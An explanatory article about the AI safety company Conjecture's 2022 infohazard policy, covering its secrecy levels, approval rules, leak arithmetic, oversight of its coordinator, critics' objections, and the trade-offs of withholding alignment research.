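# Conjecture's Infohazard Policy and Its Cognitive Emulation Agenda

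## What was Conjecture, and what did it mean by an infohazard?

Conjecture was a London company that worked on AI safety. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it around the beginning of 2022, and Leahy was chief executive. It became known in that small field for two decisions. In July 2022 it published its internal rules for keeping risky research secret, and in February 2023 it announced a new main research programme, cognitive emulation, while withholding most of the technical detail under those rules.

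The founders worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their builders and users intend, even when the systems are very capable. People in the field distinguish this from capabilities research, which increases what AI systems can do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. In its founding announcement, Conjecture (2022) said that it defaulted to "short timelines", meaning that it expected AGI soon, and that the first AGI would probably come from existing machine-learning methods. These beliefs are a reason to worry about capabilities research, since each advance leaves less time to solve alignment.

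### From EleutherAI to a company

Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, an online collective of volunteers that they had started with Leo Gao in July 2020. OpenAI had recently built GPT-3, a large language model (a program that learns to predict text and can then write it), and had kept the model private. EleutherAI set out to build an equivalent and give it away. The group released the Pile, a large collection of training text, in December 2020, followed by the models GPT-Neo in March 2021, GPT-J that June and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. EleutherAI believed it was the largest model of its kind that the public could download. Leahy had argued in 2021 that such releases would help alignment by giving researchers outside the big companies large models to study.

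In 2019, as a student, he built a model patterned on OpenAI's GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version. He planned to publish his model, but others talked him out of it. He released it in November, a week after OpenAI released its largest GPT-2.

Conjecture announced itself on 8 April 2022, about two months after GPT-NeoX-20B came out. Most of its early staff were also part of EleutherAI. In Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), the founders later said they had started a new organisation because alignment needs organisations that can direct people and resources in a trustworthy way, and giving EleutherAI more computing power would not have produced one.

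The founders set up the new organisation as a for-profit company with products to sell. Conjecture argued that this would let it raise money quickly and keep its freedom to do alignment research, since a company that appeals to many investors can pick those who support its mission. Investors put in roughly $10 million in 2022. They included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In the comment thread under the announcement, Leahy wrote that he held the only board seat, and that the founders had a supermajority of the voting shares and hoped to keep both indefinitely. No investor could therefore overrule the founders on what to publish.

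Conjecture grew from four people at the end of 2021 to at least 22 in 2023, according to anonymous critics who counted LinkedIn profiles. They guessed that about a third of the staff worked on products. The first product, a transcription program named Verbalize, came out in early 2023.

Accounts of the founding date differ. The same critics put it in late 2021, while the company's entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives 2022. Conjecture celebrated its second anniversary in February 2024. It was therefore probably founded between late 2021 and early 2022. The accounts probably differ because some count from the first team and others from the company's formal start.

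Conjecture's first research agenda proposed studying language models as simulators of many kinds of text, rather than as agents with goals, the usual view. It also proposed scaling mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained neural network performs, to models with billions of parameters. Conjecture planned work on the history and philosophy of alignment as well, and an incubator for independent researchers. The company intended to do all this "without pushing the capabilities frontier", although it also meant to train and study state-of-the-art models, which tends to lead to capabilities advances.

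### Nondisclosure by default

In the announcement, Conjecture named the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post their work, as its main outlet. It described its publication model as "non-disclosure-by-default", meaning that research would stay inside the company unless an internal review cleared it for release. It gave infohazards as the reason, a term that for now can be taken to mean information that does harm by spreading. The non-disclosure principle later governed cognitive emulation too.

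Readers who knew EleutherAI noticed the contrast, and one asked in the comment thread whether the founders had changed their minds and whether they would keep releasing their models. Leahy answered that EleutherAI had never had a rule of releasing everything, and would not, for instance, have released a model stronger than any that existed at the time. He said it would carry on as before, separately from Conjecture. But he conceded that something had changed: EleutherAI had run into difficulties with infohazards, because an open community has few ways to contain what its members find.

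Leahy's main argument was that publication can't be undone, whereas a group that holds back a result can still publish it later. He said the purpose of keeping results private by default was to give researchers time to think. He wanted people to share information deliberately, and said he did not want to make publication as hard as possible. Conjecture would also keep its models private by default, though it might release one in a particular case after consulting alignment researchers outside the company.

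Leahy also explained why a safety company would keep some of its research secret. He thought it "almost guaranteed" that serious alignment work on current systems would produce ideas that make those systems stronger. One could argue, he wrote, that poor alignment is among the main things that limit how useful today's models are. If so, a method that gets a model to do what its user wants also makes the model more powerful. This account is plausible, but it is awkward for Conjecture, because the better its alignment research went, the more of it the company would have to suspect was dangerous to share.

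Publication cannot be undone, which is a good reason to pause first but leaves open how long the pause should last and who should end it. In April 2022 Conjecture had no written answer to either question, though Leahy said the company was drafting a policy.

### What the word covers

"Infohazard" is short for "information hazard", a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) uses it for the risk that true information, by spreading, does harm or enables somebody to do harm. Bostrom set aside false information, whose dangers he thought mostly obvious. The category is still very wide, and includes both the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and the ending of a film one has yet to see.

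Several of Bostrom's subdivisions bear on AI research. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as a blueprint for a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, a capable developer who learns that a bomb can work by nuclear fission may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already in print, which shortens an adversary's otherwise huge search. Bostrom added that clumsy suppression has the same effect, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. He used "development hazard" for progress in a field that creates dangerous capabilities, regardless of who is competing at the time. His main example was nuclear physics before the Second World War, and he listed artificial intelligence as a possible future one.

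Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is no response, because the benefits of knowledge outweigh the harm and ignorance has dangers of its own. When a response is needed, one option is to put less effort into discovering the information. He also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

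Conjecture's policy opens with the complaint that "infohazard" is underspecified and used in two senses. In one, the information harms the person who hears it, who would therefore rather not hear it. In the other, the information makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads or falls into the wrong hands. Conjecture adopted only a small part of the second sense, covering information that brings AGI closer by adding to the capabilities of companies, teams or people who act without restraint. It expressly left out anything that would merely embarrass the company or damage its reputation.

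The policy's examples all concern the speed of training, the process in which a network learns from data. Infohazards include code that trains networks faster, new techniques for doing so, and new theories that lead to such techniques. Conjecture also counted it as a leak if outsiders learned that the company had used a published technique to speed up training, or even that it was interested in using one. These last two examples are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, and they extend the rule well beyond new discoveries. A company that cannot reveal its interest in a known method has little room to describe its secret work, even in outline.

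Deciding whether a fact is an infohazard also requires prediction, because one has to guess before publishing it what other people would do with it and whether that would speed up AGI. Conjecture acknowledged this uncertainty, writing that some infohazards are not very bad to spill and others are really bad, and that it is usually unclear beforehand which is which.

### The quarrel over the word

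People on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, had been asking for such rules for some time. *Information Hazards*, an index of the forum's posts, lists a call by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy for an AI infohazard policy as early as September 2020. It also lists an objection to the word "infohazard" from 15 July 2022, two weeks before Conjecture's policy.

The objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for some two decades. *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argues for keeping the term for the unusual case in which hearers themselves would say "don't tell me that". His standard example is a spoiler for a novel. Knowing a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials, by contrast, would not harm the average person and might well benefit them, but society would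 be better off if nobody knew it than if everybody did. He worried that "infohazard" had picked up strange and mystical connotations from the personal sense, and that people would attach these to the much more mundane collective danger. After trying "sociohazard" and "outfohazard", he settled on "exfohazard" for the collective kind.

One reply under Yudkowsky's post defended the older usage. The commenter wrote that people who work on defence against biological weapons sometimes use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense, while the sense in which knowledge harms the knower is quite rare in practice. The commenter thought the rarer sense should get the new name, and had proposed "cognitohazard" for it some years before. Conjecture kept "infohazard" for the collective sense, though it thanked Yudkowsky among those who had given feedback on the policy. Its choice of word did little harm because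 the company said plainly which sense it meant.

Yudkowsky's distinction matters more than his vocabulary, because hearers want to avoid one kind of information and obtain the other. Nobody needs a confidentiality agreement to keep a spoiler from people who don't want it. But every AI company would like a faster way to train networks, so only rules and loyalty keep such a method secret. An ordinary business would also guard it for commercial reasons. Bostrom's typology has a separate entry, the intellectual property hazard, for the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's methods. Conjecture was a for-profit company, and much of what it called infohazardous would also have been worth protecting as a trade secret. That does not show that its stated motive was false, but an outsider could not tell the two motives apart by looking at what the company withheld.

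### Dates

- **8 April 2022:** Conjecture announces itself and states its "non-disclosure-by-default" model.
- **29 July 2022:** It publishes its internal infohazard policy.
- **November 2022:** It publishes a retrospective on its work so far.
- **25 February 2023:** It announces cognitive emulation, or CoEm, a plan to build AI systems that reason in human-like, understandable steps.
- **2023, some months later:** Anonymous critics publish a long assessment of the company.
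- **2 December 2024:** Conjecture publishes a roadmap for what it now calls "cognitive software".
- **March 2026:** Leahy reportedly announces that the Conjecture project is drawing to a close and that he is joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI.

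## How did the infohazard policy work, and who could check it?

The policy that Conjecture published on 29 July 2022 named the people who had to agree before secret research could leave the company. It set no date on which a secret would lapse or have to be reconsidered.

Conjecture gave three reasons for publishing the policy, an internal document. Readers could hold the company to its own rules ("shame on us if we break this principle"), organisations with similar rules could talk to each other more freely, and people with better ideas could send them in. Conjecture also hoped that similar rules would spread, but later reported that many organisations had expressed support and none had publicly committed to a similar policy. Readers on LessWrong sent criticism, most of it friendly. In a comment on Leahy, Black and colleagues' *Conjecture* (2022), a retrospective on the company's first eight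 months, Ben Pace counted the policy among the company's "pretty thoughtful" work, though he disagreed with parts of what he had read.

### What the policy covered

The rules applied to employees, interns and outside collaborators, but not to earlier conversations. They covered only direct infohazards about AGI capabilities. To hide other kinds of information, the company would have to extend the scope explicitly, so staff could point to the text if a manager tried to use the policy to hide an awkward fact. Conjecture called its five examples "presumptive" infohazards, meaning that staff should assume they were hazardous. All five concerned faster training, and the last was simply the company's interest in a published technique.

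Conjecture wrote the policy to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, and left protection against spies for later rules. It also left its computer-security procedures out of the published text.

The five examples are clear, but they give little help with the cases an alignment company would meet most often. For example, a researcher might work out why a language model fails at a certain kind of reasoning. The result does not make training faster, but someone else might use it to fix the fault and build a stronger model. Conjecture's general test for such cases was that any new project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should start as secret. Since Leahy thought serious alignment work was almost bound to produce such progress, staff who applied the test literally would have started nearly all their work as secret.

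Conjecture softened the test in advice attached to the policy, which staff were to consider but did not have to follow. Employees could discuss an idea without treating it as secret if it would help alignment and they thought it had only a very small chance of boosting capabilities. If they had any doubt, they should assume the risk was real. Conjecture did not say how small "very small" was, so two careful people could read the advice and reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment.

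A reader made this objection in a LessWrong discussion a few months later. The reader wanted help deciding whether a given idea was hazardous, and why, but found that Conjecture had mostly described a process. They concluded that the real standard was either the judgement of the project leads and the coordinator or a document that Conjecture kept private. The objection is fair, although Conjecture could answer that nobody can write good criteria before seeing some cases, and it did promise to return with better guidelines for assigning levels after some months of trial. But Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a second version on the company's website, contains neither the guidelines nor the promise. That version is still dated July 2022, but it is probably the later text, because in one place it gives job titles instead of the names of the people in charge.

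### Secret, private and public

Conjecture classified every project as secret, private or public. Secret information was for named individuals, who could include people outside the company. Private information was for named groups, such as all of Conjecture, or Conjecture and Redwood Research, another alignment organisation. Staff could share public information with anyone, though Conjecture still asked them to use discretion. It treated anything posted on an open forum as public and assumed that this could not be undone.

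Conjecture preferred to assign a level to a whole project, or a whole repository of code and notes, instead of to each idea. It reasoned that people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. It accepted that some harmless material would be kept secret as a result.

Each secret or private project needed an access document that listed who knew about it. For a secret project, the list had to include the infohazard coordinator, Leahy. The document also contained a "whitelist" of facts that the people who knew the secret had agreed to share more widely. Sharing a related fact that was not on the whitelist broke the policy, even for the coordinator.

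Whitelisted facts counted as private, and nobody could put private information in a forum post or a paper. Members of a secret project could therefore agree on a short description of their work for colleagues, but they could not post it on LessWrong without taking it through the full procedure for making information public.

Secrecy also applied inside the company, on a "need to know" basis. An employee on a secret project could tell colleagues that it existed but nothing else. Ideally, people with no need to know would not learn how many secret projects there were, who worked on them or what they were about.

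The arithmetic of leaks was Conjecture's main reason for dividing up its secrets in this way. If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, and each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's, then the probability that they all keep it is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. For 30 people the results are:

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | Chance that all 30 keep it |
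|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

Conjecture concluded that its secrets would leak if it told them to the whole company. This follows if each employee has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, since a leak would then happen about four times in five, and it follows even more clearly at 90%. At 99%, however, the secret would be kept about three times in four. Conjecture gave no reason to place its staff at either end of this range, and it did not say what period the percentages covered. The period matters because, as Conjecture noted, a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years.

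The calculation also assumes that each person keeps or leaks a secret independently, which is doubtful in a small company where everyone hears the same warnings and copies the same habits. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a careful culture, in which each person keeps a secret with probability 99%, or a lax one, in which the probability is 91%. The average is 95%, but the chance that all 30 people keep the secret is about 40%, almost double Conjecture's 21%. When people's reliability rises and falls together, assuming independence overstates the risk of a leak. Telling 30 people a dangerous fact would still be unwise, but the percentages are only rough.

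Dividing the staff into small groups limits how much one person can leak, but it doesn't make a leak somewhere in the company less likely. If each person is 95% reliable, a group of five has a 77% chance of keeping its secret. But if a company of 30 forms six such groups, each with its own secret, the chance that nothing leaks from any group is still 21%, because all 30 people have to keep quiet. Someone who talks can reveal only one of the six projects, except for the coordinator, who belongs to every group and could reveal everything.

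### Speaking, writing and slipping up

By default, staff were to share secret and private information aloud and keep it out of messages and documents where possible. Conjecture acknowledged that writing is more useful for coordinating work, but wrote that it leaves more traces, often without the writer's knowledge. It warned that Google Docs keeps the editing history, so a reader may recover deleted passages. Conjecture made an exception for the access document, which it called a minor security hazard worth having. The preference for speech also made the policy harder to check, because if people mostly talk about why a project should be secret, there may be little to examine a year later.

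If someone asked directly, employees were to be "meta-honest", which meant admitting that they were following a policy that hid some things and explaining why. They were not to volunteer this, and in most conversations Conjecture advised them to talk about other work and avoid implying that infohazards existed. For example, an employee who was asked at a conference what Conjecture was working on would describe the public projects and might add that there were others the company did not discuss. An outsider who did not ask whether Conjecture was hiding anything might never learn that it was.

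A LessWrong commenter suggested that Conjecture prepare official statements about its work, so that staff would not have to judge during a conversation what a sentence might reveal. The commenter recognized that a file of these statements would itself be highly sensitive. Conjecture mostly advised employees to slow down. If someone at a social gathering had an idea close to a secret project, an employee could listen but could not discuss the project, even if the two might never meet again. An employee who let something slip was to tell the project lead and the coordinator before going back to the people who had heard it.

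Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy. Anyone who leaked information intentionally, including senior leaders, would be dismissed immediately. Conjecture expected mistakes, promised particular leniency in the first few months, and asked people to report them quickly so that it could improve the rules. Unless a leak was especially serious, nobody would lose their job for raising a concern in good faith.

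Conjecture also thought about how secrecy would affect its staff. Most were young immigrants who socialized mainly with colleagues, and much of their conversation was about projects. The company reasoned that lonely or stressed people are more likely to reveal secrets, which made emotional strain a security problem too. It considered making sure no one worked only on secret projects, and adding a trusted friend to a project, who would know only its outline, but it guaranteed neither. It also wrote that it should by default avoid employing people who struggle to keep secrets.

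The whole company was to meet once a quarter to discuss what was working and what was unclear, while project leads updated their access documents. Employees could also read the policy and suggest changes at any time. The quarterly review was ordinary staff's best chance to object to the rules, but its stated subjects were the policy's wording and the accuracy of the access documents, not whether a particular project should still be secret.

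### Moving a project from one level to another

When a new project began, the coordinator and the project lead were to discuss what information it covered, in what form that information already existed, who knew about it and who should know. They then chose a level. The rules for starting a secret, widening it and ending it were these:

| Change | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Start a project as secret | Anyone could ask. The default was to accept, and Leahy had the burden of proof if he wanted to refuse. |
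| Add a person to a secret | Any member could propose it. If another member objected, Leahy decided. If nobody objected, he could still veto. |
| Secret to private | Every member of the project and the coordinator had to agree. |
| Private to public | Every member had to agree, and the members had to win a strong majority of outside "trusted sources". |
| Public to private | Conjecture advised against it. |
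| Public or private to secret | The person proposing it had the burden of proof. The coordinator had to agree, and in most cases the project lead too. |

Conjecture deliberately made it easy to start secret projects and hard to end their secrecy. To refuse a request for a new secret project, Leahy had to show that the matter was too complicated to accept immediately. But an employee who wanted to make an existing public project secret had to make the case personally, partly because hiding something already public can draw more attention to it. So the simplest course for a worried employee was to leave the public project alone and start a new secret one alongside it.

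The policy listed changes from secret to private and from private to public, so a secret project had to become private before it could be published. But Conjecture also told its staff to use the private level sparingly, because it was clearer to make information either secret or public.

The unanimity rule added a further obstacle. Suppose that a project has ten members, counting the coordinator, and that each has a 5% chance of objecting to release, independently of the others. All ten would agree about 60% of the time, and 30 members would agree only 21% of the time. The 5% is invented, and real colleagues would probably agree more often, because they look at the same evidence and can persuade each other. Still, as one commenter pointed out soon after the policy appeared, the more people at Conjecture knew a secret, the harder it became to open it to the rest of the company. By Conjecture's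 own reasoning, a secret known to more people is also more likely to have leaked already.

The commenter thought this a minor bug and preferred a rule that became stricter more slowly as the group grew. In the hypothetical ten-member project, allowing release despite one objection would raise the chance of release from 60% to about 91%. But a single alarmed researcher could then no longer stop it, and Conjecture may have thought that veto worth the delay.

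Another commenter, who worked at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, objected to deciding by consensus at all. The commenter argued that an organisation that needs to move fast should give each decision to one person or let some fixed number of members block it. The commenter also worried that waiting for the trusted sources might take months rather than the days Conjecture expected, since Lightcone assumed that outside parties would always be slower than it needed. The commenter suggested that the trusted sources agree beforehand to vote within a month of any request.

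The same commenter thought the coordinator could easily become a bottleneck and proposed deadlines for him. The coordinator would answer questions about sharing private information the same day, ideally within three hours, and decide within two days whether to add someone to a secret. For a change of level, he would give his view within five working days, and then either refuse or have a plan under way within two weeks. Without deadlines, a project might finish two months late because its members were waiting for permission to talk to colleagues who could help. Neither version of Conjecture's policy sets such deadlines.

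### An invented case

To see how the rules fit together, suppose a researcher, Mara, works on a public interpretability project that studies a small language model. Her team plans to post its results on the Alignment Forum. She notices that the model stops learning from certain training examples very early. If someone could identify those examples in advance and skip them, a similar model would need less computing power to train.

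At this stage Mara has only a suspicion. The policy advises her to treat the idea as hazardous until she has checked, and to raise it in person with her project lead or Leahy, not in the team's chat. In such cases, Conjecture suggests splitting off a secret project to find out how dangerous the idea is. Mara asks for one, and Leahy accepts, as he does by default.

The four people on the access list are Mara, Leahy, an engineer who will run the tests, and the project lead. They move Mara's notes into a folder that only they can open. They whitelist one sentence, that Mara is spending some time on a question about training data, so she can explain to her colleagues why she is busy. The rest of the public team carries on without knowing what she saw. A month later Tom, another member of that team, notices the same pattern. Mara proposes adding him to the access list and the engineer objects,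 so Leahy decides.

If the tests show a large gain in training speed, the project stays secret, with no required review date. Mara might also want to make the original public project secret, since others could follow the same path to the idea. She would have to convince Leahy and probably her project lead, and the team's earlier posts would remain in circulation.

If skipping the examples instead gains nothing, the binding rules require two steps to make the result public. First, the four members agree to make it private, perhaps to the whole company. Then all four agree again, and a strong majority of the trusted sources approve. Conjecture did not define a strong majority, so if there were four of these outsiders, it is unclear whether three would be enough. Conjecture wrote in its advice that a direction that proves safe "could be updated to be public", as though this took one step.

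If someone outside Conjecture has already published a method for skipping examples, Conjecture's interest in the method is itself a presumptive infohazard. Reporting that the method failed would reveal that interest, so a harmless result could remain secret for the same reason as a dangerous one.

### The missing outsiders

In July 2022 Mara could not have completed the last step, because Conjecture had not yet chosen any trusted sources. The published policy had a placeholder in place of the list, with a note that the company was still contacting people. Conjecture named Yudkowsky and three other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, as examples of people it was considering. All four had given feedback on the policy before it was published. Conjecture also invited readers to suggest others.

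In the later version on its website, Conjecture removed the placeholder and the four names and put nothing in their place. Members of a private project still had to get approval from a strong majority of external trusted sources before making anything public. The passage on senior leaders who leak still refers to a list of "Trusted Sources" above, but the policy no longer contains one.

Conjecture may have chosen reviewers without publishing their names, or it may have let its researchers consult anyone they liked. Either would have given a project some outside opinion. But the outside check was the part of the policy that most needed to be publicly visible, and readers could not judge it because they could not tell whether the reviewers existed, how many there were, or whether they were independent of the company.

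### Who could check the coordinator?

Leahy, the coordinator, had more power than anyone else under the policy. He had access to every secret and private project and helped assign each new project its level. He settled disputes about adding people, could veto additions a team had agreed on, and advised on doubtful cases. He also decided whether a leak had been intentional, and therefore whether someone lost their job for it. Conjecture said it had a coordinator so that staff had someone to consult, and so that the company's leader knew what it was working on and what it had chosen to leave alone. Leahy was also the chief executive and, by his own account, the only member of the board.

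The anonymous critics who assessed Conjecture in 2023 thought the policy concentrated power in Leahy, even by the standards of a technology company. They regarded the rules themselves as fairly ordinary and compared them to the limits on sharing information between projects at hedge funds or in classified research. But because only Leahy could see everything, they worried that other employees might not know the details of much of the company's work, or even that it existed. Employees would then find it hard to evaluate Conjecture's strategy or give useful feedback on it, and might not know whether the company was adding to the danger from AI that it had set out to reduce. The critics could not tell how serious the problem was, because they did not know how much Conjecture was keeping from its own staff at the time.

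That uncertainty limits what the criticism can prove about events inside the company, but the criticism is hard to dispute as a reading of the policy. Conjecture wrote that, ideally, people without a need to know should not learn how many secret projects there were. Employees who do not know that number cannot say what share of the company's effort goes into secret projects. Conjecture also listed oversight, a shared sense of direction and avoiding duplicate work among the benefits of sharing information. Under the policy, only Leahy was in a position to provide all of these.

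The policy did limit him in several ways. Any one member could stop him from moving a project from secret to private. He had to follow the same whitelisting rules as everyone else, explain any refusal of a request for a secret project, and use his veto over new members only when he had private information against them. The people who knew a secret could see how he reached his verdict on a leak, which Conjecture said put his reputation at stake. On a joint project with another organisation, that organisation's coordinator also had access.

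Most of these safeguards protected against careless release, including by Leahy, but did little to stop him from keeping too many secrets. Anyone could propose changing a project's level, but employees outside a secret project might not know it existed, and any one of its members could block the change. Only Leahy could compare the projects and judge whether the company was hiding the right things, however well the safeguards worked within each one.

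If the suspected leaker was Leahy himself, Gabriel Alfour would judge the case. The policy gave the order of succession as Leahy, Alfour, Sid Black and Adam. Conjecture left out Adam's surname, but he was presumably Adam Shimi, who ran its incubator. Alfour was a co-founder, and the people who knew the secret could follow the case. But he would be judging the chief executive he ran the company with, possibly over a secret he had not known about. Conjecture saw the difficulty and wrote that it "may opt" to bring in outside reviewers from its list of trusted sources. It never published that list, so the outside review of Leahy had the same gap as the outside review of publications.

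The later version replaces the names in the order of succession with job titles, from the chief executive through the heads of strategy and technology to the research leads. But Conjecture left the four names in the passage about leaks, which looks more like hasty editing than a change of substance.

The commenter from Lightcone made the simpler proposal that two people should know every secret. The commenter was concerned that Leahy, as chief executive, would find it hard to plan if he could not talk through the whole of the company's work with anyone. A second person who knew the same facts could also have told him when he was wrong. The added security risk would have been small, since by Conjecture's arithmetic a second person who is 99% reliable lowers the chance of keeping a secret by about one percentage point, though a leak by that person could expose every project.

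The nondisclosure agreements bound the employees and interns who signed them, but the critics noted that the policy did not legally bind Conjecture, and that Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it. They pointed out that he had gone from building an organisation that worked in the open to running one with some of the strictest secrecy rules in the field. They thought he might change course again, and advised readers to treat the policy as a short-term stance. One commenter replied that organisations change their minds all the time, and that it was unfair to hold a change towards more caution against Leahy. Another argued that a policy without legal force was still better than no policy.

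Both replies are reasonable, but they defend Leahy's decision to adopt the rules, while the critics were asking whether outsiders could rely on them. Conjecture had published the policy partly so that people could shame it for breaking the rules, but they first had to find out about a breach, and a leak was the kind they could most easily have noticed. Outsiders couldn't see whether a project had stayed secret for too long, whether one member had blocked a vote, or whether nobody had consulted a trusted source. Neither version of the policy commits the company to publish how many projects were secret or how often it released one. In July 2022 a commenter asked for a follow-up in about six months on how the rules were working, but added that Conjecture might have trouble providing one without leaking something.

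## Were the reasons for withholding the work good ones?

Conjecture gave outsiders little way to check what it withheld, but some of that research may have been dangerous enough to justify withholding it. The company explained why it thought so in the policy and in replies to readers, and it was fairly candid about the drawbacks of secrecy.

### The case for secrecy

The case for withholding work starts with Leahy's belief that serious alignment research almost always turns up ways to make AI stronger. In a reply to a reader on LessWrong, he wrote that Conjecture would probably publish much of its interpretability work but could not commit to that, because some of the work was almost certain to reveal things like obvious ways to train a network more efficiently. This is plausible, since a researcher who finds out which parts of a network do useful work also learns which parts waste computing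 power. Leahy later added that EleutherAI, too, had delayed some discoveries because of the risk and had never released others. He gave no examples, so readers could not check this claim.

In the policy, Conjecture wrote that AGI was not many years off, that companies were already racing towards it, and that people did not really listen to organisations that took alignment seriously. The case for withholding work would be much weaker if any one of these claims were false. If AGI were fifty years away, bringing it forward by a month would do little damage. If nobody were racing, few people would hurry to exploit a published result. If the leading companies listened, Conjecture could publish a result with a warning and expect them to respect it.

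The belief that AGI was close has held up fairly well. In 2026, Paul Christiano, whom Conjecture had considered as an outside reviewer, still thought AI would probably start improving much faster within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

Leahy's point that nobody can undo a publication is stronger because an idea can become more dangerous with time. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a guide to dangerous information about biology, has a category for information that is harmless today but may become harmful after future advances. The same can happen in AI. A training method that needs more computing power than anyone owns in 2022 is useless to a rival that year but may be valuable three years later. Whoever publishes it has to guess how people will use it for years to come.

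Conjecture also worried about drawing attention to methods that other people had already published. AI engineers have far more papers than they can test. If they learn that a team with experience training large models has picked a particular method, they know which paper to try next, even if the team doesn't explain how the method works. Several of Conjecture's staff had worked on EleutherAI's models, so their choices might have had some influence on engineers, though much less than a choice by OpenAI or Google would have had.

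The policy's list of considerations also includes the phrase "Functional Decision Theory", followed by a warning not to mess things up for everyone. Under this theory of rational choice, a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Conjecture did not spell out how it applied, but the concern was presumably that if a few hundred researchers each think one careless post makes no difference, together they may reveal a good deal.

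### The view that almost everything should stay private

A writer on the EA Forum went much further than Conjecture. The writer wanted people to keep nearly all ideas about AI, including alignment results, among trusted alignment researchers, and to use LessWrong for teaching people to think clearly. The writer argued that alignment researchers need to succeed before capabilities researchers do, so ideas should be judged by whether they help alignment more than capabilities, and thought that almost none do.

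The writer's main reason was that capabilities researchers far outnumber safety researchers and have far more money, so they will make more use of whatever anyone publishes. The writer also thought that a few changes can turn a safe design into an unsafe one, so publishing a safe design means publishing most of an unsafe one. Even if an idea is already in print and 85% of the way to being widely known, the writer argued, people should avoid pushing it to 87%.

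The size of the capabilities field also supports the opposite conclusion. A larger field is more likely to exploit a new idea, but also more likely to have found it already or to find it soon. Several larger companies may already have an insight that a twenty-person company reaches in 2022, in which case publishing it gives them little.

The weakest part of the argument is the further claim that alignment researchers need other people's ideas less because they already tend to think more carefully. This flatters those researchers and differs from Conjecture's own experience. Conjecture wrote in the policy that asking many people about one's work "helps a lot".

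The writer conceded that no system existed for sharing such research privately, and advised readers to keep their ideas to themselves. Readers who would find this difficult were told to stop thinking about AI and do something else. The writer accepted that this would make alignment harder, but thought it would slow capabilities research by more. In the writer's view, alignment depends more on steps that must be done in sequence, so extra years help it more than extra people do. But researchers who can't talk to each other also take longer over each step. Silence helps alignment only if it slows capabilities companies more than it slows alignment researchers, and the writer estimated neither effect.

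Conjecture did not adopt this view, and its advice to staff allowed some discussion of ideas that seemed very unlikely to advance AI capabilities.

### What secrecy costs

Conjecture's infohazard policy restricted information sharing but also listed its benefits, including oversight, a shared direction, less duplicated work, and less incentive for employees to slow down colleagues to make themselves look better. These are mainly benefits of sharing inside a company, and Conjecture gave up some of them when it divided its staff into separate secret projects.

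Conjecture also wrote that 99% of ideas "are not solutions, they are brain food", and that all of their expected value lies in sharing them. The figure is presumably rhetorical, but the point is good. Most research ideas are wrong or incomplete, and are useful because they prompt someone else to think of a better one. If Conjecture's estimate is even roughly right, keeping an ordinary idea secret wastes nearly all of its value.

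The remark also supports the other side, since an incomplete idea may give ideas to an engineer at a capabilities company as much as to an alignment researcher. Whether to share such ideas therefore depends on who is likely to read them.

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a broader case against secrecy in his essay *The Weapon of Openness*. According to *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a review on the EA Forum, he argued that when rivals compete to develop a technology, the long-term costs of secrecy outweigh the benefits, so more open societies tend to outperform more secretive ones. The argument does not transfer easily to Conjecture, because Kantrowitz was writing about how a country can get ahead of its adversaries, whereas Conjecture wanted to avoid speeding anybody up. The costs he described also take a long time to build up, and Conjecture doubted that there would be that much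 time.

But Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information that people need for public decisions, and that part applies well to Conjecture. Leahy spent a lot of time talking to British policymakers about the dangers of AI. If Conjecture wanted a government to prefer its way of building AI to the usual one, officials would eventually have needed evidence that it worked.

### A test, with two invented examples

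The two sides can be put into one rough calculation. It needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the idea would speed up capabilities research at all;
- *t*, the number of months by which others would get it sooner because of the publication;
- *h*, the harm done for each of those months;
- *v*, the value of the outside criticism and reuse that secrecy would prevent.

Withholding pays when *p* × *t* × *h* is greater than *v*.

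Harm and value have to be measured in the same unit, and a convenient one is a month of one alignment researcher's work. Suppose that 300 people work on alignment, and that AGI arrives one day sooner for each month earlier that other companies get a useful idea. Each of the 300 then loses a day of work. Together they lose 300 days, or about 10 researcher-months if every day counts as a working day, so *h* is 10.

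An alignment company might have both a trick that speeds up training and an argument that a certain design is safe, for example because no part of the system can act without a check by another part. All the numbers are invented.

| | Training trick | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it speeds up capabilities (*p*) | 50% | 2% |
| Months sooner that others get it (*t*) | 6 | 6 |
| Harm per month, in researcher-months (*h*) | 10 | 10 |
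| **Expected harm of publishing** | **30** | **1.2** |
| **Value of criticism and reuse (*v*)** | **3** | **20** |
| Better choice | Withhold | Publish |

The value of 20 for the safety argument comes from assuming that ten people would otherwise spend eight months building on it (80 researcher-months), and that outsiders have a one-in-four chance of finding a fatal flaw before that work starts. The training trick gains little from criticism, because its inventors can run it and see whether it works. Nobody can test a safety argument that easily, so it needs readers who will try to refute it.

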